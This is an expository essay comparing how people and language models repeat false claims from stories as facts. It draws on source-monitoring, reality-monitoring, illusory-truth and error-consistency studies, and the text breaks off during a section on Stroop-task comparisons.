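Training a language model on a document changes a huge number of weights slightly, but it doesn't store the document's title or date alongside each claim. The model can still name sources when its training text includes them. For example, it can state that Hogwarts comes from the Harry Potter novels because many documents mention this. But the origin of Hogwarts is another piece of general knowledge, and the model has no memory of reading the novels.

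The closest human parallel is the proposed association between Santa Claus and fiction, which would work even in people who don't remember learning it. A similar association in the model's weights could explain why the unmodified Qwen model that Sutradhar and Roger tested sorted famous fictional names almost perfectly.

### Telling its own words from the user's

A model can have a source in its context window and still fail to use it correctly. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six models on a simpler distinction than fact versus fiction. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. For a model, the researchers took this to mean separating the user's words from the model's own.

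One experiment on a language model used pairs of related words from lists that psychologists use to induce false memories. In some trials, the model received both words, such as "thread" and "needle", and had to copy the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. It then had to classify the second word as external (supplied by the user) or internal (supplied by the model).

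All six models classified 100% of their own words correctly when the question came straight after each pair. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to simple lookup, since the word was still in the text. The models also leaned towards answering "internal", so the perfect score overstates their ability. On the user's words, results ranged from perfect to about chance. Some models had failed to copy the word, which leaves no clear right answer about its source. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, failed to copy 63.2% of the user's words in one version of the test.

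In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before classifying any of the words. In half of the runs, they received feedback after each answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Delayed test | User's words | Model's own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The averages are only a little better than guessing. Without feedback, the models tended to answer "external", so they scored well on the user's words and badly on their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B misclassified all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback removed the overall bias but didn't raise average accuracy, partly because Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers systematically.

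Llama 3.3 70B did much better. Ranjan and colleagues measured performance with *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of any bias towards one answer. A score of zero means no discrimination, and a score of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for someone with no bias. Without feedback, Llama scored 2.01 in the shorter test and 1.62 in the longer one, so a language model can do this task reasonably well. Feedback raised the score in the shorter test to 2.28, but the model then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

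The "delay" here differs from a delay for people because the pairs stayed in the conversation, where the models could in principle still access them. The researchers kept the software's default limit on context length, so the earliest pairs would have dropped out of any conversation that exceeded it. Unless that happened, most of these models misattributed words whose source was still in the text.

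People doing closely related tasks score well above chance but far from perfectly, and like the models, they tend to mistake imagined words for perceived ones. But words with related meanings make people more prone to false memories, while in the first experiment they made the models slightly less likely to miscopy a word. Ranjan and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative because the human studies had different designs.

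None of this measures whether a model can tell fiction from fact. If a user pastes in a short story and an encyclopedia article, both come from outside the model, so it could score 100% on this test and still answer "St Petersburg". The results are most relevant to fiction the model wrote itself. Suppose a user asks for a story in which St Petersburg is the capital. If the model later treats its own sentence as something the user reported, it may repeat the claim as fact. The word-pair experiments didn't test this, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment on current models, using sentences from stories instead of single words.

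### Learning which sources to trust

A model's weights hold no record of reading a document, but the text around a claim can affect how strongly the model learns it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) demonstrated this by inventing two sources and giving each a track record.

The researchers used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and a set of questions about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings, and the training text included definitions linking many of these strings back to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which stood for the two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if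 a definition with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen".

In a second stage of training, the model saw only new definitions, with no questions or answers. All were accurate, whichever tag they had, yet the model later answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it could only have come from what the model had learned about the tags.

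The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the ones with the reliable tag more when answering questions. A reader can likewise repeat what a dubious narrator said without relying on it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the tags may have acquired meanings close to "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false".

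The gap between the tags grew when the tags predicted accuracy better, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion weights. It is hard to explain why, when asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. This order reversed when the researchers combined the two stages into one. The results are good evidence that the model treated the two familiar tags differently, but there is less evidence that it learned a general trust in the reliable source.

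Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that attributing false claims to respected institutions made no difference to how well a model learned them, possibly because the finetuning text gave no evidence of how reliable those institutions had been. The random tags, however, perfectly predicted which definitions would help with the questions. A model can learn to discount a source, but it may need many examples of the source being wrong.

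Novels probably give a model few examples that teach it to discount claims about real places. Most novels set in Paris put it in France, and a model that discounted everything in them would lose useful information. Knowing that a text is a novel is a good reason to doubt that a wizard in it exists, but a poor guide to whether its geography is right. A model may therefore learn to discount the wizard and still learn the wrong capital for a real country. Human readers have the same difficulty with a source that mixes facts and inventions.

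*The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* explains that people tend to update their beliefs based on sources they view as reliable, but don't always store the source with the belief. This is consistent with the narrator experiments by Houghton and colleagues, where readers repeated fewer errors from a narrator who seemed less credible.

### Which part of the human account applies to which leakage

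In the human account, people can remember a claim after forgetting where it came from, and they then have to judge its source from whatever evidence remains. Forgetting doesn't explain a model's error when the story is still in the context window, so only the judgment is relevant. A model that answers "St Petersburg" may have misattributed the claim, as most of the models did with words in the delayed test, or it may have attributed the claim correctly but misinterpreted whether the question was about the story or the real world.

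The human comparison works much better for a claim in a model's weights, at least when the person "just knows" something, because neither has a source for the claim. It works less well for a student who has just read a story. The dementia study suggests that the student's errors depend heavily on episodic memory, and a model answering from its weights has no episodic memory of its training. This may be one reason why a single passing mention can mislead a student, while Llama typically needed thousands of documents before it adopted a false claim.

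Training reproduces only part of a reader's ability to judge reliability. A reader can distrust a narrator while reading, and before answering a question later, she can try to remember who made a claim. In the experiment with random tags, training produced something like that distrust. When the model later answers without the document, it can reason about whether a claim is plausible, but it can't check who made it.

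A memory store can avoid mistaking fiction for fact if the software saves each claim with a label such as "from a story the user wrote", which human memories usually lack. Without the label, the model is in much the same position as a reader who remembers what a story said about a country's capital but forgets that it came from a story.

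## Attention, absorption and the reader's purpose

A reader can remember which story a claim came from and still repeat it, because she never noticed that it was false. This seems to happen often, since people reading fiction rarely check its facts unless a task makes them do it sentence by sentence. A language model doesn't get bored or swept up in a plot, but it could give the same wrong answer because developers train it to go along with what a user seems to want.

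### Warnings, simpler texts and slower reading

According to Dreyer's *Research Bulletin* (2013), Marsh and Fazio began *Learning errors from fiction* with the idea that readers need motivation, spare mental capacity or both to catch errors. On that view, a warning should supply motivation and simpler text should free up capacity, but neither made students rely less on the errors. Rapp and colleagues add that warnings failed whether they came before or after the story.

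In the third experiment, students pressed a key each time they noticed an error while reading. They then repeated fewer errors on the test, but Dreyer reports that they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had flagged. Houghton and colleagues' readers gave false answers about as often after neutral stories, although someone who flags an error probably knows the right answer and should do better. Missed errors were a bigger problem. In a sentence-by-sentence task of this kind, readers caught about 30% of the errors, though they knew enough to catch at least 70%.

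Lack of time doesn't explain why readers missed so many errors. Fazio and Marsh presented stories more slowly in another experiment from 2008, and readers repeated more of the errors afterwards. Rapp and colleagues list this among the unsuccessful interventions. If leakage depends on how many errors readers retain and how many of those they use as facts, the extra time probably helped them retain errors without making them more suspicious.

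Other sensible ideas failed too. Rapp and colleagues report that when Eslick and colleagues pointed out possible inaccuracies to readers, the readers relied on those inaccuracies more. Rapp had also had people recall the correct fact just before they read the false one, but that didn't help either.

### Correcting the story by hand

Rapp and colleagues suspected that readers have to compare a claim with what they know as they read it. They asked 28 students to read the story "The Kidnapping" and correct any facts that looked wrong. The students then judged whether statements were true in everyday life. In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 96 students to only read the story, highlight its errors or correct them. This version of the story left out the arguments that characters had given for each claim.

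The table shows how often students misjudged a statement.

| Task while reading | After false claims | After true claims | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story, reading only | 29.4% | 14.5% | 15 |
| Original story, correcting | 18.5% | 14.1% | 4 |
| Shortened story, reading only | 19.5% | 9.4% | 10 |
| Shortened story, highlighting | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Shortened story, correcting | 8.6% | 10.2% | −2 |

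Students who had read an unrelated detective story got 14.5% of the same judgments wrong, as did students who had read the true claims. The 15-point gap in the first row therefore reflects harm from the false claims, with no sign that the true ones helped.

Highlighting worked about as well as correcting, so readers didn't need to write down the right answer to benefit. The groups were small, and one of the three tests of the benefit fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who corrected the story spent about 24 minutes on it, compared with just under 20 for those who only read it, but the benefit remained after Rapp and colleagues adjusted for time.

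The benefit was concentrated in the errors that students had marked. In the last experiment, students who corrected the story later misjudged 4.0% of the claims they had marked and 26.8% of those they had missed. Part of that difference must come from prior knowledge, because people are more likely to mark an error if they know the truth. Still, the students who corrected the story did no better on the errors they missed than students who had only read it, so a critical frame of mind wasn't enough when they overlooked the particular claim.

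### Whether disbelief takes extra effort

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people automatically believe a statement as they take it in, and that rejecting it requires a second, active step. Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in an experiment described in Marsh and Yang (2017), *Believing Things That Are Not True*. Participants read crime reports and recommended prison sentences. They knew that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. Half of them did a second task while reading. These distracted participants were more likely to act as if the red statements were true, and they recommended longer prison sentences when those statements made the crime sound worse.

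Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice similarly held that readers accept what a story tells them unless they make the effort to disbelieve it. This fits the failure of general warnings, since a reader who has agreed to be careful still has to make that effort for each claim. It fits the other results less well, because simpler text and more time should have helped if effort were the main obstacle.

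Gilbert's participants only had to remember to discount the text in red, whereas readers in the story experiments had to find the errors themselves. People often miss errors even when they know the correct fact. For example, many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark don't notice that it should be Noah. Marsh and Yang explain that people accept close matches because everyday speech is full of small mistakes, and that they become less tolerant as errors get more blatant. St Petersburg is a close match for Moscow because it is a former capital of Russia. A reader who doesn't notice an error won't try to disbelieve it.

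The story experiments may also exaggerate how passive readers are. Rapp and colleagues acknowledge that some experimental texts could discourage people from evaluating what they read. A reader has little reason to check a passing reference to the world's largest ocean in a story about something else.

The idea that belief comes first doesn't transfer easily to models. The unmodified Qwen model that Sutradhar and Roger tested already distinguished false facts from true ones as it read them, but it could still respond as if the false ones were true, so the problem was how it used the claims. A model also does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text on page 300 as on page 1, and it doesn't get tired. Researchers could add a second task to the prompt, much as Gilbert gave people a second task, but a higher error rate wouldn't show that the two tasks had competed for a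 limited supply of attention.

### Absorption in a story

*Transportation* is a reader's absorption in a story, including her attention, emotions and the scenes she pictures. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that readers who are more absorbed are more likely to change their real-world beliefs to match the story. If so, fiction might be an especially strong source of error.

Fazio, Dolan and Marsh tested this in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* by putting the same kind of misleading references into either a coherent story or a list of sentences. Readers found the story more engaging but learned more errors from the list, probably because they paid less attention to incidental details in the story. In support of this explanation, readers who had to fill in missing letters, which drew their attention to individual words, learned more errors from the story but no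 more from the list.

These experiments count strongly against the idea that absorption makes fiction unusually likely to mislead readers about incidental facts. They don't show that absorption has no effect on scrutiny, because an absorbed reader could be less critical and also remember fewer details, and the test would measure only the combined effect. Transportation may matter more for claims central to the plot, but the evidence is mixed. Rapp and colleagues measured transportation after students read "The Kidnapping", whose characters discuss each claim at some length, and found no correlation with the students' errors. With only a few dozen readers, they could easily have missed a modest correlation.

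Lists may have the opposite effect on models than on people, since the models that Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained learned least from structured lists. The comparison is loose because the invented events had no true version to compete with, but it is a reason not to predict a model's response to stories from a human theory of absorption. A vivid story can change a model's answers through its wording, its length or its similarity to the training text, even if the model is not absorbed in it.

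### Does the word "fiction" change how people read?

In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave each participant one of four short Dutch stories by the same young writer. The introduction described him either as a columnist inspired by real events or as a fiction writer inspired by his imagination. About 1,800 people completed the main questionnaire. This description made no difference to how long they took to read the story, how absorbed they were or how well they later recognized pictures of its events.

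Earlier studies found that people read a text faster and remembered its events better when they thought it came from a newspaper, and remembered its exact wording better when they thought it came from a novel. Hartung and colleagues suggest that these differences came from the reader's purpose. People open a newspaper to find things out and a novel to enjoy it, but when they read for pleasure, they may read a true story in much the same way as an invented one.

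The researchers concede that a line about the author may have been too subtle to work. They also didn't test whether readers believed anything in the stories, so readers who were equally absorbed may not have been equally likely to believe the stories' claims. *Amazing but true*, another study of truth labels, suggests that readers rely more on factual stories when they update their ideas about reality. A label might therefore change what people do with a claim afterwards without changing how they read it.

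### Answering the question the tester seems to be asking

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. A user getting help with a story set in a Russia ruled from St Petersburg will probably prefer an answer that sticks to the premise over one that keeps correcting it. A model trained on such preferences could answer "St Petersburg" to a question about the capital of Russia that doesn't mention the story, because it interprets the question as being about the story. On this *cooperative-answer explanation*, the model misinterprets what the user wants, and it would still answer "Moscow" to someone who clearly wanted the real capital.

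There is some evidence that models adjust to what the user seems to want. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, followed false paragraphs much more often when told to rely only on the text. When challenged, models also tend to abandon claims introduced by a prompt, as one would expect if they had adopted those claims only to suit the user.

The same doubt applies to the students. Marsh and Yang describe the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people expect what others say to be truthful and relevant. A psychologist who gives students a story and asks them about the world's largest ocean five minutes later seems to be treating the story as relevant. Rapp and colleagues accept that people are more likely to retrieve a story's errors if they expect to need what they read. In the experiments by Marsh and colleagues, readers knew they were using the stories.

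The evidence suggests this explains only part of human leakage. Rapp and colleagues asked students what was true in everyday life, and the false claims still doubled the error rate. They also worried that students might be using a shortcut, because all the extra statements on the test in the earlier experiments were false. A student could have done well on those statements by accepting whatever had appeared in the story and rejecting everything else. When half of the extra statements were true, the shortcut no longer worked, but students who had only read the story still made twice as many errors after false claims.

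The failure of warnings is further evidence that students were not simply trying to give the answer the experimenter wanted. If they had been, they should have stopped relying on the story once the experimenter said it contained errors. This argument works only for facts the student knew, because a student who didn't know which ocean is the largest might still write "Atlantic" after a warning, for lack of a better guess.

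### A question that separates the two explanations

Adding "in the real world" to a question makes it less ambiguous, but it can also prompt people to check an answer they would otherwise have given without thinking. If the error then disappears, the tester can't tell whether the respondent had misunderstood the question or had simply been careless. A better wording would make the real answer the helpful one without mentioning truth, errors or the story:

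> My sister is filling in a geography worksheet for school. What should she write for the capital of Russia?

Someone who answered "St Petersburg" to the plain question only to go along with the story should now answer "Moscow", since the story is no use to the sister. Someone who now believes the claim, or who thinks of "St Petersburg" first, should repeat the mistake. The stakes are as low as in an ordinary quiz, so people have little extra reason to be careful.

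Half of the participants should get the plain question and half the worksheet question, because anyone who saw both might repeat the first answer to be consistent. For a model, the tester can ask each question in a separate conversation that contains the same story. Both wordings also need a neutral version of the story as a control. Suppose the leakage score were 30 points for the plain question and 5 for the worksheet question. Most of the apparent leakage would then come from how the respondent understood the plain question. If the scores were 30 and 28, the cooperative-answer explanation would account for very little of the leakage.

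The result could easily differ between people and models. If the worksheet question removed most of a model's errors but few of the students', the two would have made the same mistake for largely different reasons, and the human error rate would do little to explain why the model gave the answer.

Researchers could follow up by asking for both the story's capital and the real one. This tests whether respondents can tell the two apart when prompted, not whether they do so unprompted. Marsh and Yang describe an experiment in which students rarely plagiarized when they had to say whose idea each one was, but did so much more often when they only had to come up with new ideas. The question about both capitals should therefore come last, and some items should have the same answer in the story and in reality, so that respondents can't succeed just by giving two different answers.

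### Which human interventions work as prompts

Some of the interventions can go into a prompt almost unchanged. Others rely on limits that a model doesn't have, or affect a model differently.

| Intervention | Effect on people's errors | Closest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | No reduction | The same warning in the prompt |
| Simpler text | No reduction | The same text, though a model has no tired reader's attention to free up |
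| Slower presentation | More errors | None, because a model doesn't read at a variable pace |
| Possible errors marked by someone else | More errors | The same marks in the prompt |
| Recalling the correct fact before reading | No reduction | Asking the model for the fact before showing it the story |
| Checking or correcting each claim | Fewer errors | Telling the model to list the story's factual claims and judge each one |
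| Fantasy setting | Fewer errors | The same change of setting |
| Greater absorption | No clear effect on incidental facts | None, though a tester can vary how vivid the story is |

A model's written reasoning resembles a human reader's error checking only if the model uses it to examine the story's claims. Asking a model to reason for longer is not necessarily equivalent to presenting a story more slowly, because a person who reads slowly may not think about whether the text is true.

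The first prompt to try is one that makes the model judge each claim, since this worked best with people. It may work even better with models, because the verdicts stay in the context window while the model answers, whereas the students had to hand back their corrected booklets before the test. For the same reason, recalling the fact beforehand could help a model even though it didn't help people. A model that wrote "Moscow" before reading the story can still read that answer when it answers the question.

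## Whether similar behaviour shows a shared cause

If telling a model to judge each claim in a story reduced its errors, as correcting the story did for students, people and models would have one more thing in common. Someone might then conclude that their errors have the same cause. The argument has three premises:

1. People and language models both repeat false claims from stories as facts.
2. The same conditions raise and lower the rate in both.
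3. A shared mechanism is the best explanation of these similarities.

The evidence that people pick up false claims from fiction is much stronger than the evidence that models do. Models have repeated false claims from prompts and training documents at rates from 1% to 90%, but few of those texts were stories. Still, some models clearly do something similar under some conditions, which is enough to begin the argument that the two share a cause.

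The premise about conditions is shakier. The table compares the results that the two literatures have in common.

| Condition | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The error is plausible | More errors | Training implants it more easily |
| A warning comes with the text | No reduction | Little or none for plausible claims, some for absurd ones |
| A list replaces the story | More errors | Less learning |
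| The source is less credible | Somewhat fewer errors | No difference for named institutions, a small one for tags with a bad track record |
| The learner already knows the truth | No protection | Probably some protection |

People and models respond similarly to plausibility and, when claims are plausible, to warnings. They respond differently to lists, and their knowledge may protect them to different degrees.

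Even where people and language models make similar errors, the similarity is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because many different mechanisms would produce it. For example, a simple spelling checker and a tired proofreader both miss "form" typed for "from" more often than they miss "frmo". The checker misses "form" because it is in its word list, while the proofreader misses it because she reads for sense and sees the word she expects. Similarly, almost any system that learns from text will absorb a plausible error more easily than an implausible one, because the plausible error fits what the system has already learned.

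Models also learn from text that people wrote. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model trained on their writing may make the same mistake. The text is then the shared cause of the error, so the error is not evidence of how people or models process a claim.

### Four kinds of sameness

People and models could be alike in outcome, in sensitivity to conditions, in computation or in physical process. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) use two sorting methods to show that different computations can produce the same outcome. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger items after it, then does the same to each part. The same computation can also be carried out by different physical processes, since a clerk with index cards and a computer chip can both run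 Mergesort.

You can't tell from a sorted list alone which algorithm sorted it, but you can find out by timing the algorithm on the right input. A basic version of Quicksort that always picks the first item as the pivot becomes very slow when the list is already in order, while Mergesort does not. A longer list wouldn't help, because both would slow down. A change in conditions therefore shows which mechanism is at work only when the candidate mechanisms respond to it differently.

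Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, found that people and OpenAI's GPT-4o were both worse at reading upside-down faces but made different errors. The researchers showed them photographs of the area around a person's eyes and asked which of four words best described what the person was thinking or feeling. On a set of photographs published after the model's training data ended, GPT-4o did better than people on upright faces but worse than chance on inverted ones.

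People and GPT-4o also made different mistakes with inverted faces. People tended to mistake "threatening" for "angry" in both orientations. GPT-4o made the same mistake with upright faces, but with inverted ones it systematically chose "scared", which was people's least common error. Checking only whether inversion lowered accuracy would have shown the same effect in people and GPT-4o and missed this difference.

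The dispute is about computation, since people who say "people do it too" don't mean that a model has neurons. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defend this focus in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They argue that if the definition of a mental capacity included its physical makeup, silicon computers would by definition lack every human capacity, and no experiment could bear on the question.

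### Why default acceptance might suit any learner

The strongest case for a common cause doesn't require people and models to compute in the same way. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016) argue in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep* that the same processes give people both accurate knowledge and false beliefs. People tend to believe what they hear because most of it is true, and they take ease of processing as a sign of truth because it usually is one. They make inferences from what they know and build new knowledge on old. They accept claims that roughly match their knowledge, since comparing every claim carefully would take too much effort.

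Accepting claims by default can be more accurate than checking them when most claims are true. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 of every 100 claims a learner meets are true. A learner who accepts everything judges 95 correctly. A second learner checks each claim, catching 80% of the false ones but wrongly rejecting 10% of the true ones. This learner accepts 85.5 true claims and rejects four false ones, so it judges only 89.5 correctly. If only half of the claims were true, the first learner would judge 50 correctly and the second 85.

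This calculation doesn't depend on anything specific to brains or model weights, so it should apply to any learner whose material is mostly true. On this view, leakage in both people and language models is a side effect of learning efficiently from mostly reliable information.

*Negatively-biased credulity and the cultural evolution of beliefs* points out that the best level of credulity depends on how harmful it is to believe something false compared with disbelieving something true. If a false belief did ten times as much harm as a missed truth, accepting all 100 claims in the first example would do 50 units of harm, and checking them would do 19.5. Ignoring a true warning about a danger is usually more harmful than heeding a false one, so according to the paper, people are likely to be especially credulous about hazards. A model faces no such danger, but it could pick up the same bias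 from human writing.

There is direct evidence that people's default depends on how much of what they see is true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* used an online experiment with 4,947 people to study the tendency to judge a statement as truer if one has seen it before. The effect was much smaller among people who saw mostly false information than among those who saw mostly true information. Most people in the mostly false condition didn't show it, and some seem to have adopted the opposite strategy of believing repeated claims less.

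*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* proposes that a general readiness to believe is also an adaptation to mostly accurate information. In one experiment, people who had just seen many true headlines more often mistook a false headline for true, while people who had just seen many false headlines more often mistook a true one for false.

Accepting claims by default is useful to people because most claims are true. This account fits language models less neatly, because their basic training improves their predictions of text, whether or not the text is true. If characters in a novel call St Petersburg the capital on page 1, they will probably still do so on page 50, so a model predicts page 50 better by going along with the claim. Accepting claims by default therefore helps a model partly because texts tend to be internally consistent.

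Like people, models can learn to rely less on a bad source, as the experiment with random tags showed. But a shared reason for having a default doesn't predict how large the leakage will be or how long it will last, and it gives little reason to expect a remedy that works for students to work for a chatbot.

### Whether the errors fall on the same items

Two students who each get 20% of a test wrong may have missed the same questions or entirely different ones. Geirhos and his coauthors measure this with *error consistency*, the extent to which two decision makers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what chance would produce given their accuracies. They calculate it using Cohen's kappa (κ).

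If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the agreement expected by chance is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two deciders each get 80% of the items right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they instead agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In a test of 100 items, 12 of each decider's 20 errors would then fall on the same items, compared with four by chance.

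A κ of zero means that the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a negative κ means that they overlap less. Geirhos and his coauthors treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. For example, Mergesort and Quicksort would have perfect consistency even though they sort in different ways.

In one study, people and 16 image-recognition networks were compared on unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. People tended to find the same pictures hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more than people did. But the consistency between people and networks was close to zero for two of the three kinds of pictures. The networks and the people must have relied largely on different things, even where both did well.

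More recent vision models have come closer. *LAION-C (2025)*, a benchmark of images unlike those the models trained on, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. In *More Accurate, Less Human (2026)*, which tested people and vision models on visual grouping, κ averaged 0.489 across all 45 pairs of ten human observers, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a κ of 0.45 against people might therefore be about as consistent with them as they are with each other on some tasks, so researchers need to measure κ between people on the same items.

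Error consistency between people and language models has not been reported for any of the experiments on learning from fiction. The usual κ is based only on whether each answer is right, so it would treat a reader who answers "St Petersburg" and a model that answers "Kyiv" as agreeing, even though only one has repeated the story. The tester should instead score each answer by whether it repeats the story's false claim. The test should also use facts that both the reader and the model knew beforehand, because shared ignorance of obscure facts could otherwise look like shared leakage.

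Very different leakage rates also limit how high κ can be. Suppose a model leaks on 1% of the items and a reader on 30%. They would agree on 69.6% of items by chance. Even if all of the model's leaks were on items that also misled the reader, they would agree on only 71%, and κ would be about 0.05. A low κ here is almost no evidence about whether the causes are the same. Testers would have to adjust the stories until both leakage rates were moderate.

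A high κ wouldn't establish a shared cause either, because people and models might make the same errors just because those errors are the most plausible. It would be more useful to compare errors that are equally plausible. If people and a model still made the same ones, the overlap would need a more specific explanation.

### Repetition and belief

The *illusory truth effect* is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. The statements don't come from fiction, so the effect differs from leakage, but it is a good test case because researchers have given the same statements to people and to language models.

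Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in 1977 by having students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not they were true. Later experiments found that ratings keep rising with more repetitions, but rise most at the second encounter. Vanderbilt University (2020) reported that the effect appeared regardless of age or prior knowledge.

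Psychologists usually explain the effect by *fluency*, since a statement is easier to process the second time. But familiarity can also make people like something more or think it more important (the *mere exposure effect*). To show that repetition affects belief in particular, researchers need to compare truth ratings with ratings of other qualities.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave 100 new statements to 1,000 people in the UK and to 1,000 simulated participants produced by GPT-3. Each participant first rated some statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful they were), then rated a second batch, half of which they had already seen.

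Earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a middling statement by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, on a scale from 1 to 6. It had no reliable effect on the other three ratings for either. For both, seeing a statement again didn't raise its truth rating if they had already rated it for truth, and exposure raised truth ratings less for statements that had seemed truer to begin with.

A theory based on people would have predicted these GPT-3 results well. But people and GPT-3 often rated individual statements very differently. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0, or "definitely true".

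People and GPT-3 were also exposed to the statements differently. GPT-3 kept no memory between prompts, so Griffin and colleagues listed the earlier statements and ratings in the second prompt. The model could read them while it gave its new ratings, but people had to remember them. The researchers considered finetuning GPT-3 on the statements instead, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school. Repeated text becomes more predictable to a language model, which may be a counterpart of fluency, but the experiment didn't test that.

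Griffin and colleagues compared using language models in psychology to using mice in drug research. They acknowledge that mice share much of their biology with people through common ancestry and that language models don't. They suggest that learning from the same language as people might make up for this.

### Four models, four patterns

If exposure to human language were enough to produce the effect, most language models should show it. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested this in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, using the same 100 statements with four newer models, each playing a social media user. In a single conversation, the model saw five news feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed, and then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

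The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than unseen ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma showed a genuine illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose the most. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama became slightly more likely to accept repeated statements but rated them lower on every other measure. Repetition didn't make GPT-5-nano more likely to accept a claim, and the changes in its truth and importance ratings were not statistically significant.

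Even Gemma's pattern isn't quite the same as the human one. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment both rose by more than half a point, while neither rose among the people Griffin and colleagues tested. The tasks differed too much to tell whether this difference comes from the model or the news feeds, and no people took the newer version of the test.

The other posts in the feed also accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statements themselves. All four models were small, so larger ones could behave differently. But the results show that a language model can learn from enormous amounts of human writing without picking up the illusory truth effect. Any claim of a shared cause should therefore specify which models it covers.

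### A case for shared mechanisms

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with a missing word. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the missing word is whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". "Colder" is right because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often choose "warmer". This resembles reverse intrusion, since what usually happens when someone turns on a stove overrides what the scenario states.

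People answered 71% of the questions correctly, but their errors depended on details that should have made no difference. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of answers were correct, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% were. When a second group saw some of the questions again, people tended to repeat their mistakes, and some justified them, so they were not simply guessing.

One model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, was less accurate on the kinds of questions that people also got wrong more often. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across the 22 combinations of question type and format (1 is the maximum). Averaging smooths out many differences between individual questions, where the match was only moderate.

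Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off some of the model's *attention heads*, small components that pass information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to specific content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Others responded to abstract relations, such as whether the object was north or south of Ali. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

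This is better evidence about the cause of the model's errors than any comparison of scores, because it shows that the model's resemblance to people depends on heads that respond to specific content. However, switching off those heads also reduced the model's accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance may be due to general damage.

The evidence about people is much less direct. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't inspect or change human representations in the same way. Their inference that people match patterns is based on which errors people make, how consistent those errors are, and how well the content-sensitive heads predict them. But as the sorting example shows, a system with a different internal process could make errors that the heads also predict. The most accurate models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, resembled people less because they avoided many of the human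 mistakes.

### When the errors differ

Tests by Hou and colleagues, published in July 2026, give reason for caution about inferring a shared cause from a shared effect. One was a text version of the Stroop task, where the participant must name a color and ignore a conflicting color word. The conflict lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% in people and from 92.6% to 55.5% in the models. When there was a conflict, the models gave the word they were supposed to ignore 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

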